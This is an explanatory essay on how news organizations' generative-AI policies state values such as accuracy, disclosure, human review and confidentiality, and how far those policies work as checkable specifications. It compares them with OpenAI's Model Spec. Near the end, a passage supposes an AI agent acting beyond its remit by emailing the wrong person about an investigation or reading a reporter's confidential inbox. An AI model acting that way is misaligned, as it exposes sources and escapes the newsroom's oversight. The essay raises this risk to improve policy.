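# Newsroom policies on generative AI as specifications of machine values

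## What a newsroom AI policy is, and how it can be read as a specification

A newsroom AI policy is a news organization's written rules for its own use of artificial intelligence. Outlets publish these rules under names such as guidelines, code, charter or principles, and some keep a longer version for staff only. A typical policy lists values the newsroom wants to uphold, such as accuracy or openness with readers, and sets out what journalists may do with AI, who has to check the result and what the audience must be told. Nearly all such policies date from 2023 or later, because the tools they govern came into wide use only after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public in November 2022.

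### What the tools do, and how they go wrong

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound on request. Most of the text tools use a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text which words are likely to follow others. Journalists use generative AI to transcribe interviews, translate articles, summarize long documents, draft headlines or whole stories, and make illustrations.

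Journalists use AI mostly for routine tasks. In the Reuters Institute's late 2024 survey of 1,004 UK journalists, *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, 49% used AI at least monthly for transcription or captions, 33% for translation and 30% for checking grammar or copy. Only 10% used it that often to write first drafts, and 6% to generate still images. The survey also counted older, rule-based automation as AI, so not all of this use is generative. Mayhew (2026), in *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds*, describes a study of 448 respondents in 86 countries in which transcription and translation were again the most common uses, at 78%.

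A language model produces likely words, but a likely sentence can be false, and the model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right. In *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), a set of interviews in the Columbia Journalism Review, an editor at another Wisconsin outlet recounts how the Wisconsin State Journal lost a reporter over a local development story that included a business, its owner and a quotation from the owner, all invented by AI. An editor reading such a story for sense would find nothing wrong, because the quotation is grammatical and attributed to a speaker whose opinion is plausible for a business owner.

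Plausible errors do more harm in a newspaper than in most trades, because readers rely on it to report accurately what happened and who said so. An invented quotation is therefore about the worst error it can print. Routine tasks such as transcription carry the same risk, since a misheard word can end up in a published quotation. Translation tools can also render doctors as men and nurses as women. *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism* (2026), a research briefing from the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), singles out this error as hard for non-experts to notice.

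Fluent AI text also influences the person checking it. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* cites a 2026 working paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, who ran three studies with 1,372 participants. People adopted the AI's answers even when the researchers had deliberately made them wrong, and their confidence still rose. The research is at an early stage, but it is directly relevant to newsrooms because nearly all of them rely on a human reader to catch the AI's mistakes.

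### From editorial codes to AI policies

Newsrooms had written rules long before ChatGPT. An editorial code sets out journalists' duties to their readers and the people they write about, such as to be accurate, correct mistakes and protect sources. House style is an outlet's rules on language, structure and presentation, including spelling and headline format. A copy editor can easily tell whether a writer has spelled out a number that the stylebook puts in figures. But experienced people disagree about whether a story is fair, and newsrooms have mostly settled that question by arguing, with a senior editor deciding.

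Editors have written supplements to the code for new technologies such as photo editing and social media, and CNTI finds that these earlier policies resemble the AI ones. They tend to open with what journalism is and ought to be, then explain how the technology can help and which uses are prohibited. They also share the weakness of vague wording. A photo policy might forbid "excessive" retouching, for example, and leave photographers and editors to disagree about how much is excessive. One study of journalists' tweets found that they generally followed their employers' social media policies, even where those policies restricted what they could say, but willingness to follow a policy is of limited use when the policy does not make clear what to do.

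The first AI policies appeared within months of ChatGPT's release. Wired and the Associated Press were among the earliest to publish one, and the AP's stressed accuracy, fairness and speed and relied on human editing to guard against misinformation. Other outlets looked at these early policies. Tess Jeffers, who heads newsroom AI and data at the Wall Street Journal, told CJR that very few guidelines existed when the paper wrote its first draft in 2023, and that Wired's work and an early roundup by two academics had helped. The Fix's *From headlines to algorithms*, an article on an academic comparison of 52 such policies, attributes this copying to a pattern sociologists describe, in which organizations unsure what to do imitate established ones. It says the BBC and other early movers probably served as templates.

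The World Association of News Publishers (WAN-IFRA) surveyed the industry in spring 2023 and found that about half of the 101 respondents were using generative AI in their newsrooms, but only 20% had guidelines for it. Felix Simon, one of the researchers behind the academic comparison, told The Fix that many outlets hardly used AI yet, some were waiting to see, and others had guidelines they did not publish.

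### How many newsrooms have a policy

In the Reuters Institute's UK survey, which gives one of the most recent figures, 60% of journalists said their main news outlet had protocols or guidelines on at least one of the AI issues listed. The share was 44% for human oversight, 43% for data privacy, 42% for transparency and 27% for bias and fairness. On most issues, around 70% of journalists at publicly owned outlets reported guidelines, compared with around 40% at commercial ones.

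These figures are shares of journalists. The share of outlets with a policy is probably lower, because large groups and public broadcasters employ more journalists and their staff are more likely to report a policy. The response rate may also have been low; the researchers put it above 5.5% but could not say by how much. People interested in AI may have been more likely to respond. The fieldwork ended in November 2024, so policies have very likely become more common since.

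AI policies were much less common in the Global South, where about 80% of 221 journalists told the Thomson Reuters Foundation in late 2024 that their newsroom had none. CNTI repeats this figure in its briefing but adds that it has almost certainly changed. The reasons CNTI gives for the lack of policies may last longer. They include a lack of technical expertise, the difficulty of getting a whole organization to agree, and the speed at which the tools change.

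For its 2026 article, the Reuters Institute interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries and found that some newsrooms still have no formal AI policy, often because nobody has time to write one. Their journalists use ChatGPT and similar tools without formal oversight. Many outlets have guidelines, a committee drawn from several departments and a rule that a person checks AI output before publication. A few larger organizations, including the BBC and the Finnish broadcaster YLE, have appointed staff to work full-time on responsible AI.

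### Values, rules and specifications

Someone who knows only that an outlet has guidelines on transparency knows very little about what its journalists must do. It helps to distinguish four terms that policies tend to mix together. A *value* is something the newsroom wants its work to honour, such as accuracy, with no statement of how. A *rule* states what people must, may or must not do in a particular situation. A *specification* describes required behaviour precisely enough that someone can check whether people or systems complied. The word comes from engineering, where a buyer who orders a bolt states its diameter and tolerance so that an inspector can measure what arrives. To *operationalize* a value is to turn it into rules, tests or software that people can follow and check.

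AI developers face the same problem and have written about it more bluntly than most editors. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that "Be honest" is a good value but not a full procedure for deciding what to do. It also says that a rule is well written if one reader can take a realistic case and produce a response that a second reader recognizes as clearly following or breaking the rule. Some hard cases will remain, but if readers disagree about ordinary ones, the sentence still only states a value.

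Five questions bring that test to bear on a newsroom policy:

1. What triggers the rule?
2. What act does it require or forbid?
3. Who is responsible for the act?
4. What is exempt?
5. How would anyone detect a breach?

The instruction "be transparent about AI" expresses a good value but fails as a specification in five ways. It doesn't define which uses of AI trigger it, so it could cover both a reporter who ran a spelling checker and one who let a chatbot write the story. It doesn't specify what to do, so a line at the foot of the article, a page on the website or a frank answer to a reader who asks would all satisfy it. It doesn't assign the task to anyone, and it doesn't establish what is exempt. Finally, it doesn't define compliance, so no one can identify a breach.

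"Label any machine-translated article at the top" works far better as a specification. The trigger is a machine-translated article, and the act is putting a label at the top. The word "any" appears to rule out exemptions, though an editor would soon want to know whether the rule covers an article with a single translated quotation, or one that a human translator has reworked from a machine draft. The rule also leaves open who adds the label, and in a busy newsroom a job shared by the reporter, the translator and the web producer can easily go undone. Anyone can see that an article has no label, but not that a machine translated it, so the newsroom needs a record of what went through the translation tool to detect violations.

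A few more words would close most of these gaps. The policy could say that the editor who publishes an article puts the label above the first paragraph if more than half of the text began as machine output, and that the translation tool keeps a log, which the standards desk samples each month. Two people working independently could then apply the policy and reach the same result.

A reasonable objection to writing policies this way is that rules and lists of dos and don'ts quickly go out of date. Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish outlet Zetland, told CJR that his company prefers principles for this reason. The objection applies more to rules tied to a particular technology than to precise rules in general. The translation rule names no tool, so it would not need rewording if the software changed. But even a rule that passes all five questions can serve its value badly, as the label does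 if it leads readers to distrust a sound translation or forgive a poor one.

Published policies may also be vaguer than the rules staff work under. Anika Collier Navaroli, a policy specialist at Columbia Journalism School, told CJR that organizations often need both a public policy and more detailed internal rules. A public document that fails the five questions therefore shows what readers can hold the outlet to, but the newsroom may still have more exact rules internally.

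### Rules for staff and specifications for a model

A newsroom policy sets rules for people, while the documents that AI developers write about their own products describe how models should behave. The best-known example is OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out publicly how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that the document is meant mainly for human readers (employees, users, policymakers). The company also trains its models towards that description and tests them against it with a set of sample scenarios.

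The March account shows how far a developer can go in settling conflicts in advance. Each instruction had a level of authority. Hard rules, mostly prohibitions, overrode any customer request. Defaults, such as tone or length, applied until a customer asked for something else. When two defaults conflicted, the text could specify which took priority. For example, the model was to be warm, but not to the point of telling a white lie.

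OpenAI has since moved some way back towards values. On October 29, 2026 it reorganized the Model Spec around five of them: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the revision dropped most of the rules on style. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it made the change because models now take more consequential actions and, much as editors have long said of reporters, need good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation.

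The difference between governing a reporter and governing a model matters most for the fifth question, detection. A developer can test a model on the same scenario a thousand times before release and count the failures. An editor cannot test a reporter this way, and learns of a breach from the published article, a log if one exists, or a reader's complaint. The remedies also differ. The Wisconsin reporter lost their job, whereas OpenAI treats a model's departure from the Model Spec as a bug and changes either the model or the spec.

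Few newsrooms can change the model they use. In the Reuters Institute's UK survey, 57% of journalists said their main outlet used only tools made by outside companies, and 9% said it relied wholly on its own. An outlet can add instructions to its prompts, and some now build software around their editorial rules, but the model's maker decides how the model is trained and which instructions take priority. Most newsrooms therefore cannot enforce a rule such as "The AI must not invent quotations" on the model. An editor can, however, enforce a rule that reporters check every quotation against the recording or their notes before filing.

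## The values the policies name and the rules that carry them

Newsroom AI policies name much the same values but differ much more in what they require journalists to do to honour them, and few explain what happens when someone breaks a rule. The evidence comes mainly from content analysis, in which researchers sort the contents of many documents into categories and count the results.

### What researchers found when they counted

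The comparison of 52 policies mentioned earlier is the most careful of these counts. Becker, Simon and Crum (2023), in *Policies in Parallel?*, contacted 207 media organizations in 12 countries. Of these, 127 never replied, 11 had no policy, seven were still writing one and ten had one but refused to share it. Some outlets feared giving away a competitive advantage, and others worried about looking amateurish. Two coders independently assessed each policy on 35 categories and disagreed on only 68 of 1,820 decisions. The detailed counts here come from the 2023 preprint, and the peer-reviewed version, *Policies in parallel?* (*Digital Journalism*, 2025), has the same main conclusions.

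Of the 52 policies, 47 mentioned transparency about AI use and 44 mentioned human supervision. Trust and accuracy were the values they named most often, though each appeared in fewer than half. Most policies listed uses they allowed (45) and uses they prohibited (35). Of the 47 that mentioned transparency, 39 did not specify how to tell readers about AI use. Thirty-three promised updates, but only two set an interval. Only four of the 52 mentioned any mechanism for enforcing the policy, and these mostly lacked detail. More newsrooms can probably enforce their rules than this count suggests, because the enforcement terms may be in an employment contract or an internal document.

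*Guiding the Way* (de-Lima-Santos, Yeung and Dodds, 2024) covers a wider geographical range, with 37 publicly available documents from 17 countries, though none from Africa or the Middle East. Some came from outside newsrooms, including documents from the software company Adobe and the British regulator Ofcom. The researchers ran a topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, and then read the documents closely. The model produced three themes (editorial values, the protection of users and responsible development), but they overlapped so much that some documents fitted no single one. In their close reading, the researchers found many shared principles but little instruction on how to apply them. The BBC, for example, promised to "champion safety and transparency" in the development of generative AI without explaining how.

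Sánchez-García, Diez-Gracia and colleagues (2025), in *Media Self-Regulation in the Use of AI*, coded 45 documents published between 2023 and early 2025. They found transparency in 43, verification of AI output in 34, copyright in 29 and data handling in 28. They reported human oversight in 44, although they name two documents without it. Generative AI featured in 42, but only 15 covered analytical AI, which finds patterns in data and makes predictions.

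A smaller study, *Local Differences, Global Lessons* (Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers, 2025), shows more clearly where individual outlets differ. It compared the policies of ten European news outlets with those of universities to find lessons for the European Union's AI Act. All ten outlets required human oversight, and none forbade AI transcription or translation. But the Dutch news agency ANP and Der Spiegel allowed AI to write articles under supervision, while the Financial Times, Le Parisien and Süddeutsche Zeitung stated that only humans write their articles.

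These studies count many of the same documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The three larger samples add up to 134 policies, but CNTI puts the number of distinct ones at 97. Kaffee and colleagues chose their ten outlets from lists that included Becker's. The samples also draw heavily on Europe and North America, and most of the texts with a known date come from 2023.

### Why the texts resemble each other

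Becker and colleagues attribute the similarity to *institutional isomorphism*, the tendency of organizations in the same field to grow alike. The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three causes of it in 1983. Coercive pressure comes from laws, public expectations and the organizations a newsroom depends on. Normative pressure comes from the profession, as people change jobs and meet in the same networks. In mimetic isomorphism, newsrooms imitate established outlets, as The Fix described.

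To look for copying, the researchers broke each policy into five-word sequences and measured how much each pair of policies differed, on a scale from 0 (the same sequences) to 1 (none in common). The most common result was above 0.6 for AI policies and between 0.4 and 0.6 for a comparison group of ten general editorial codes. The AI policies were therefore less alike in wording than the older codes, which the researchers take as a sign that convergence has only begun. The AI policies were more alike in their ideas, and on almost two thirds of the coded questions, more than 60% of them had the same answer. Earlier research on social media guidelines had found no such uniformity.

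This pattern is consistent with imitation but does not prove it. Newsrooms that share a commitment to accuracy and use the same error-prone tool could independently decide that a person should check its output. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause, but they prefer copying as the simpler explanation. Becker also told The Journalist's Resource that the organizations showed "a very strong sense of conserving journalistic values", which fits independent reasoning from a shared code equally well.

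Better evidence of copying comes from outlets that acknowledge it. The Narwhal, a Canadian magazine, says on its AI page that it borrowed language from a template by the Poynter Institute, a US journalism training organization, and from a policy written with input from more than 75 news leaders. An outlet that copies wording also copies any gaps in it. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) includes the promise that "we strive to verify anything created with generative AI", but because of the word "strive", readers can't tell whether a newsroom has kept it. de-Lima-Santos and colleagues add that texts from Western outlets may not cover risks tied to language and ethnicity elsewhere. Poor transcription of less widely supported languages is one such risk.

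### Accuracy

Guardian News & Media's *Editorial code of practice and guidance* (amended March 2026) requires journalists to "take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information". Many of its clauses reproduce those of IPSO, the self-regulator of most British newspapers, although the Guardian is not a member. Steigenberger's post for IPSO, *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, explains that the regulator's code applies to all published content, whatever tools were used to produce it.

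As a specification, the Guardian's clause does well on four of the five questions. Publication triggers it. It binds freelancers as well as staff. It lacks the asterisk that permits public-interest exceptions to some other clauses. Readers can complain to the readers' editor and appeal to a review panel, so the paper has a way to learn of breaches. The clause is weak on the act it requires, because "take care" leaves unclear whether a reporter must check an AI summary of a 200-page report against every page, against only the passages the story uses, or not at all if it looks sound.

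Under its guidelines, the BBC "must not knowingly and materially mislead audiences through any use of AI" (quoted in Broadcast's *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines*). Because of the word "knowingly", this rule on its own would not cover the most characteristic AI error, a false statement that everyone in the newsroom believed. The guidelines close much of that gap by also requiring human oversight and editorial approval for any product that uses AI. Kaffee and colleagues found that, of their ten outlets, only the BBC turned general warnings about factual errors into a requirement that staff assess AI output for "accuracy and reliability".

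Newsrooms can also protect accuracy by keeping AI away from the published text. Canada's Globe and Mail, as quoted by de-Lima-Santos and colleagues, rules out using tools such as ChatGPT to "condense, summarize or produce writing for publication". An editor can apply that rule without deciding how much checking is enough. But the rule does not cover a summary that a reporter reads only as background, and a wrong summary can still lead the reporter to misunderstand the story.

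### Attribution

Guardian journalists should "always aim to attribute information to its source". This works when the source is a person or a document, but a chatbot's answer may come with no source, or with one that does not support it. The Norwegian tabloid VG tells its journalists to treat AI-generated content like any other source, "with open curiosity and with caution". That describes an attitude, so a reporter with a quotation that an AI tool pulled from a transcript would still not know whether to check it against the recording.

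According to zdw's summary in *Ars Technica's Newsroom AI Policy*, reporters at Ars Technica, a US technology site, may not use AI to generate, extract or summarize material that they then attribute to a named source. Every attributed quotation, statement or position has to come from the reporter's own work with interviews, transcripts, published statements or documents. Reporters also may not describe material as "reviewed" unless they have examined it directly. The site had reason to be exact, because it had to retract an article with AI-fabricated quotations in February 2026, according to its *Editor's Note* (2026).

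This rule does well on nearly all of the five questions. It applies whenever words are attributed to a source, it makes the reporter responsible, and an editor can check compliance by asking for the recording or the document. It is right to cover extraction, since a tool can alter a quotation while copying it from a genuine transcript. The drawback is that reporters lose a convenient way to search long interviews for usable lines, or at least have to find each line again themselves.

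Attribution also covers credit for the writing. The Stanford Daily's *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, last updated in July 2026, bans AI drafting and treats AI-generated text as plagiarism if the writer has not clearly disclosed it to editors. The student newspaper also bans AI editing, including the use of tools like Grammarly. The rule is clear, but violations are hard to detect. Kaffee and colleagues list undisclosed AI text among the things an organization cannot currently identify reliably. The Daily's editors therefore depend on the writer's honesty, or on noticing that a draft does not sound like its author.

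### Disclosure

Nearly every policy promises openness with readers, but policies differ on what kind of AI use, or how much, an outlet must disclose. The BBC's written guidance, as quoted by the trade publication IBC, requires "any use of AI" in creating, presenting or distributing content to be "transparent and clear to the audience". Read literally, that covers a spelling checker and the software that recommends the next programme. The BBC executive Rhodri Talfan Davies has described a narrower practice, in which the corporation labels AI use where audiences might feel misled, such as live text commentaries and face-swapping to protect a contributor's identity.

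These two tests can give different answers for the same article. If AI accurately translated a routine news report, the "any use" test would require disclosure, but few readers would feel misled without a label. The narrower test is more practical, yet it makes disclosure depend on an editor's prediction of how readers would react.

The Guardian takes the opposite approach, with a policy that is vague about when to disclose AI use but exact about how. According to Journalism.co.uk's report *The Guardian updates its AI policies around training, trust and in-house tools*, the paper will add a footnote to mark any "significant" use of generative AI, such as producing an illustration or helping to analyse data. The examples help, but they leave unclear whether a chatbot's rewrite of three paragraphs counts. Sánchez-García and colleagues note that the US broadcaster NPR also relies on the word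 "significant". One outlet in Becker's sample requires a label when staff use AI "as more than a mere aid" and leaves them to decide when that is. Another outlet's policy is much closer to a specification. It requires a notice when automated processes produced a news item "wholly or partly", and it lists examples.

Few policies specify what form the notice should take. Of the eight in Becker's sample that did, three called for a note at the end, two for a mention in the byline, two for an entry in a register and one for a text box. VG requires labels to be clear and understandable but does not specify where they should appear. Even fewer policies include exemptions, though Nordic AI Journalism, an industry group, sees no need to tell readers about tools that staff use only internally. Detecting a missing label requires a record of AI use, but of the ten outlets that Kaffee and colleagues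 examined, only the Financial Times mentioned an internal register.

### Human review and accountability

Human review means that a person checks AI output before anyone uses or publishes it. Sánchez-García and colleagues quote the rule at the Swiss site Heidi.News: "No content will be published without prior human oversight." The rule clearly applies before publication and exempts no content. But "oversight" could mean reading an article once for sense, which would miss an invented quotation, or comparing every fact with its source. It is also unclear whether the reporter who used the tool may be the reviewer.

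Other outlets specify more clearly who decides. The Guardian's 2023 guidance on generative AI allowed "significant elements" of AI-generated material only with human oversight, evidence of a specific benefit and the explicit permission of a senior editor. De Volkskrant in the Netherlands also required permission from senior editors. The BBC wants a senior editorial figure to be responsible and accountable for AI use, according to Broadcast. Unlike most AI policies, the Guardian's general code lets a reporter look up whom to ask, because it lists the job titles that qualify as a "relevant senior duty editor" in Britain, the United States and Australia.

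Rules on partial use are weaker. Núcleo, a Brazilian digital outlet, promises never to let AI generate "the entire content of a publication" and never to use it as an editor or final producer. An article that AI wrote except for one paragraph would satisfy the first half of the promise, so limits on partial use depend mostly on the ban on AI as final producer. TC Business News' *AI policy* (2026) instead bars AI from the final product. The small US publication uses AI "almost like an intern", to save time and assist with tasks.

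Most of these rules assume that someone has time to read each item, but no one does when software produces thousands of short reports or a chatbot answers readers directly. The German public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk has therefore replaced the check on every item with a "plausibility check of causal structures in the data" and a check of where the data came from. Poynter allows an outlet to publish chatbot answers without prior review if the tool has clear safeguards and draws on verified material, and if editors monitor it regularly.

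Both approaches check the system that produces the articles instead of checking each article. This is reasonable when there are too many articles to read them all, but few policies contain the rules it requires. Becker and colleagues found that 34 of 52 policies required supervision of AI text at all times, while only 14 required any supervision of the algorithm. An outlet that requires constant supervision of AI text would have to break its own rule or give up high-volume automation. Poynter's wording does not specify what counts as a clear safeguard or how often "regularly" is.

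Policies also differ on who is responsible for errors. USA Today's network holds individual journalists responsible for mistakes in the AI content they use and requires them to correct any they find. The Swedish daily Aftonbladet accepts responsibility as a publisher for everything it prints, including AI output. The Czech news agency ČTK wants those who deploy a system to be responsible for what it produces. A newsroom could adopt all three positions at once, but it would need to decide who is responsible when a reporter follows the rules and an approved tool still fails.

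### Confidentiality

A reporter who pastes an interview into an outside chatbot may be giving a source's name to the company that runs it. The Associated Press therefore urges staff "to not put confidential or sensitive information into AI tools", as de-Lima-Santos and colleagues quote it. It is clear when the rule applies and what staff should avoid, but not what is exempt, because "AI tools" would include a transcription program running entirely on the newsroom's own computers, where the risk is much smaller. Such a program is often what a reporter with a sensitive recording needs.

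The word "sensitive" is also unclear. A reporter will recognize that a whistleblower's name is sensitive, but may not realize that a meeting date is too if it would let an employer identify the whistleblower. The Swiss publisher Ringier bars staff from entering sensitive data about "journalistic sources, employees, customers or business partners or other natural persons". This list does not define "sensitive", but it makes clear that the rule protects more than sources.

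The older duty is broader and vaguer. Under the Guardian's code, protecting confidential sources is a "moral obligation", which covers every way of exposing a source, including ways nobody has thought of yet, but gives no instructions about any of them. Only 28 of the 52 policies in Becker's sample mentioned source protection, which is one of the most serious promises a journalist makes.

Breaches of these rules are also the hardest to detect, because the published article shows no trace of an upload. A newsroom can log activity in the tools it provides, but not in a reporter's personal account. Claudia Báez, a consultant in CNTI's working group, reports that journalists in Latin America often use personal AI tools without oversight, including free versions with no meaningful data protection.

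### Fairness

The Guardian's code already limits prejudice in individual stories. Journalists must leave out details such as a person's race, religion or disability "unless genuinely relevant to the story". Editors can disagree about whether a detail is relevant, but they can see it and ask the reporter to justify including it.

A single story may not reveal bias in an AI system. One translation that makes a nurse a woman could be correct, and the problem appears only when the tool does this to nearly every nurse. A useful rule would require someone to test the tool on many examples, but the policies rarely require this. In Becker's sample, only 19 of 52 mentioned algorithmic bias. Of the ten outlets that Kaffee and colleagues studied, only the Guardian and Mediahuis, a Belgian and Dutch group, proposed to do anything about it. The Guardian promised to "guard against the danger of bias" in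 models and training data, and Mediahuis to "watch out for biases in AI systems and work to address them". Neither phrase specifies when to act, how to test for bias or who is responsible, although Mediahuis also promises regular checks of its data.

Two public broadcasters are more specific. Bayerischer Rundfunk is working towards speech recognition that handles dialects, which makes fairness to its audience measurable as the software's error rate for each group of speakers. Spain's RTVE prohibits four practices outright, including facial recognition and profiling people by their behaviour. Bans like these are easy to check, but they deal with conspicuous abuses and would not cover a summarizing tool that regularly dropped quotations from less prominent speakers.

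### Synthetic images

Rules on images are generally stricter and clearer than rules on text. The Guardian's guidance says that video, audio, images, montages and illustrations should "generally not be digitally enhanced or altered". A relevant senior duty editor must approve any exception in advance, and the paper must label it clearly. The rule therefore specifies when it applies, what must be done and who is responsible, and someone can look up the approval later. The words "generally" and "rare" in the guidance still require judgement, but a particular editor is responsible for exercising it.

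Among the 45 documents that Sánchez-García and colleagues coded, nine prohibited AI-generated photographs or video, including those of Business Insider, Hong Kong Free Press and Mensagem de Lisboa. Another 24 allowed AI for images within limits, often for cropping or other processing. Some bans have exemptions. The Associated Press and the Swedish agency TT may show an AI-generated image when the image is itself the news, since a report on a faked photograph of a politician may need to show the fake. VG and the Finnish agency STT allow AI illustrations.

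Newsroom policies usually distinguish realistic pictures from obvious illustrations. The Financial Times and VG ban photorealistic AI images, but ANP, Le Parisien and Der Spiegel permit image generation. Núcleo sets no limits on AI-generated graphics. Newsrooms probably find images easier to regulate because they already distinguished photographs, which serve as evidence that something happened, from cartoons, which do not. "Realistic" still leaves hard cases, such as a painterly portrait of a real minister at an event that never took place. Most readers would know from the style that it is not a photograph, but not that the event is fictional.

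### The rules side by side

Among the policies discussed so far, the wording on each value compares as follows.

| Value | Typical rule | Strictest version | Loosest version | Undefined word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Verify AI output before using it | Globe and Mail: no AI to condense, summarize or produce writing for publication | Poynter: "strive to verify" | "take care" |
| Attribution | Attribute information to its source | Ars Technica: no AI to generate, extract or summarize material attributed to named sources | VG: treat AI content like other sources, with caution | "caution" |
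| Disclosure | Tell readers about AI use | BBC: be open about "any use of AI" | Unnamed outlet in the sample of Becker and colleagues: label AI when it is more than an aid, at staff's discretion | "significant" |
| Human review | A person checks AI output before publication | Heidi.News: nothing appears without prior human oversight | Poynter: chatbot answers may appear without prior review | "oversight" |
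| Confidentiality | Keep confidential material out of AI tools | Ringier: no sensitive data about sources, staff, customers, partners or anyone else | No rule on source protection, as in 24 of 52 policies | "sensitive" |
| Fairness | Watch for bias in AI output | RTVE: four prohibited practices | Mediahuis: "watch out for biases" | "bias" |
| Synthetic images | No realistic AI images; illustrations allowed | Business Insider and others: no AI photographs or video | Núcleo: AI graphics without limits | "realistic" |

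CNTI adds "proper" and "appropriate" to the list of undefined words. Some outlets leave such gaps on purpose. The Austin Chronicle, a Texas weekly, describes its *AI policy* as closer to a "statement of purpose" than a fixed list of what is acceptable. The paper says the technology changes too quickly for such a list and that its departments have different needs. The distribution manager, for instance, already uses AI to plan delivery routes, which raises none of the questions that AI writing does.

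The point about departments is good, and the Chronicle acts on it by limiting its policy to editorial and production staff. The worry about speed, which Zetland shares, applies mainly to rules that name particular software. A newsroom can instead define "significant" by what the AI contributed, such as a published image or a paragraph of text.

### What the policies mostly leave out

The largest gap in the policies is procurement, the process of choosing and buying tools. Only five of the 52 policies in Becker's sample mentioned dependence on technology companies, and CNTI finds that few policies make clear when relying on an outside tool is acceptable. This matters because a newsroom settles many questions when it chooses a tool, before any reporter uses it. For example, a confidentiality rule is much easier to keep if the tool stores nothing than if the supplier stores everything users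 enter and each reporter has to hold back confidential material.

A purchasing rule could answer the five questions as well as any other rule. It might let staff use a tool only after it has been tested on the newsroom's own material and a standards editor has approved it and recorded the result. de-Lima-Santos and colleagues suggest criteria for choosing suppliers, terms in contracts and internal audits. The Guardian's AI principles support fair payment for people whose work goes into training the models, a value that could serve as one criterion for choosing suppliers. The Guardian is also building its own tools, but CNTI notes that only a few of the largest and wealthiest news organizations can realistically do that.

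The same gap exists for bias in models made by outside companies. De-Lima-Santos and colleagues warn that because newsrooms rarely control these models, their principles risk being "aspirational rather than operational". But an outlet can test a model's output without access to its workings. For example, it could run a story through a summarizing tool, change the names or nationalities, run it again and compare the summaries.

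The policies also give little guidance on AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. An agent might search websites, open files and send messages on a reporter's behalf. None of the rules that Kaffee and colleagues found in two or more of the news policies they studied deals specifically with such actions. Most human review rules apply before publication, but an agent can do damage before there is anything to publish, for example by emailing the wrong person about an investigation. Similarly, confidentiality rules forbid staff to put sensitive information into AI tools, but an agent with access to a reporter's inbox can read it there without anyone putting it in.

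## How the values conflict and what the policies do about it

Two values conflict when a journalist cannot fully honour both in the same story. A reporter with a public document and a week to spare can be accurate, open with readers and careful with sources, but deadlines, confidential material and tools owned by other companies make it harder to be all three. Five conflicts stand out in newsroom work with AI, and the policies clearly resolve only some of them.

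### Speed against accuracy

If the news agency Reuters reports a central bank decision 30 seconds late, clients who trade on the news can lose a lot of money. Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, in *As AI reshapes newsrooms, leading media outlets are charting different paths*, describe how the agency uses AI to avoid such delays. One in-house tool processes company press releases, another analyses financial data, and Reuters can now publish some alerts within six to eight seconds. Reuters requires journalists to verify any AI-generated claim before publication. In the few seconds available for the fastest alerts, an editor can compare a profit figure with the press release but cannot find out whether the company has changed how it calculates profit.

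Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi think Reuters may be well placed to manage the risk, because traders quickly notice a wrong number. In political or investigative reporting, an error may stay hidden for months or years.

Translation raises the same conflict, and two outlets handle it in opposite ways. When the Associated Press began experimenting with AI translation of its English stories into Spanish, its Spanish-language staff edited the copy before customers received it. *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards* acknowledges that a translation can considerably change a story. Under Nikkei Asia's *Automatically generated content policy*, machine translations skip the editorial review that the English originals go through, and the publisher disclaims liability for errors. Readers get more articles in their own language but bear the risk of mistranslation.

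### Confidentiality against verification

In 2025 Andy Sullivan, an editor on Reuters' politics desk, had to find the important provisions in a thousand-page bill before the US Congress. The media journalist Ulrike Langer writes in her newsletter News Machines that Sullivan put the text into a language model and asked it about electric vehicle subsidies and rural hospitals, instead of guessing from the table of contents.

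A bill is public, so the upload put nobody at risk. The method would be at least as useful with a leaked document, where a model could check whether names, dates and figures agree across hundreds of pages and help expose a forgery. But uploading the document would also give it to another company.

The Stanford Daily prohibits staff from sharing confidential source documents with a language model. The Austin Chronicle, by contrast, calls AI "hugely helpful" for large data dumps, including legal documents and government records, and tells readers to expect its reporters to use it in investigations.

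Other outlets rely on their agreements with suppliers. Sullivan worked on OpenArena, an internal Reuters platform whose data the company's commercial agreements with AI companies protect. Tess Jeffers of the Wall Street Journal told CJR that the Journal explains to staff why they need enterprise-grade tools. The Asahi Shimbun, a major Japanese national newspaper, adopted guidelines on November 1, 2026 that favour AI services that do not train on user input, according to Media Innovation's *朝日新聞、取材・報道でのAI利用指針を策定 生成関与時は読者に説明* (2026), a trade report with the byline "AIbot".

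Such terms reduce the risk but do not remove it. A supplier that never trains on a document may still store it for a time, and a court could order the supplier to hand it over.

### Full disclosure against labels that inform nobody

The BBC promises to be open about "any use of AI". If staff took this literally, they would label any article that drew on a machine transcript. Readers would learn very little from the label, because the same one would appear on articles that a chatbot had drafted.

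Most outlets therefore label fewer uses of AI. Laura Zelenko, who heads editorial standards at Bloomberg News, told CJR that the outlet labels significant uses of AI. The Austin Chronicle promises to tell readers about "meaningful" use, but considers transcription and translation too common to mention. But OpenNews' *Creating a Public AI Policy for Your Newsroom* reports that audiences in several studies asked journalists to disclose their use of AI.

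The content of an AI notice may matter as much as how often it appears. Cynthia Tu of Sahan Journal, a non-profit newsroom in Minnesota, told CJR that readers tended to react worse when the outlet mentioned AI without explaining how and why it had used it. This is one newsroom's impression, but it is evidence against short, uniform labels. Arlyn Gajilan, who is responsible for AI governance at Reuters, said at a conference session Langer attended that the agency did not want disclosure that would "seem somehow to change the accountability". A notice saying that AI helped write a story can look like an excuse for mistakes in the story.

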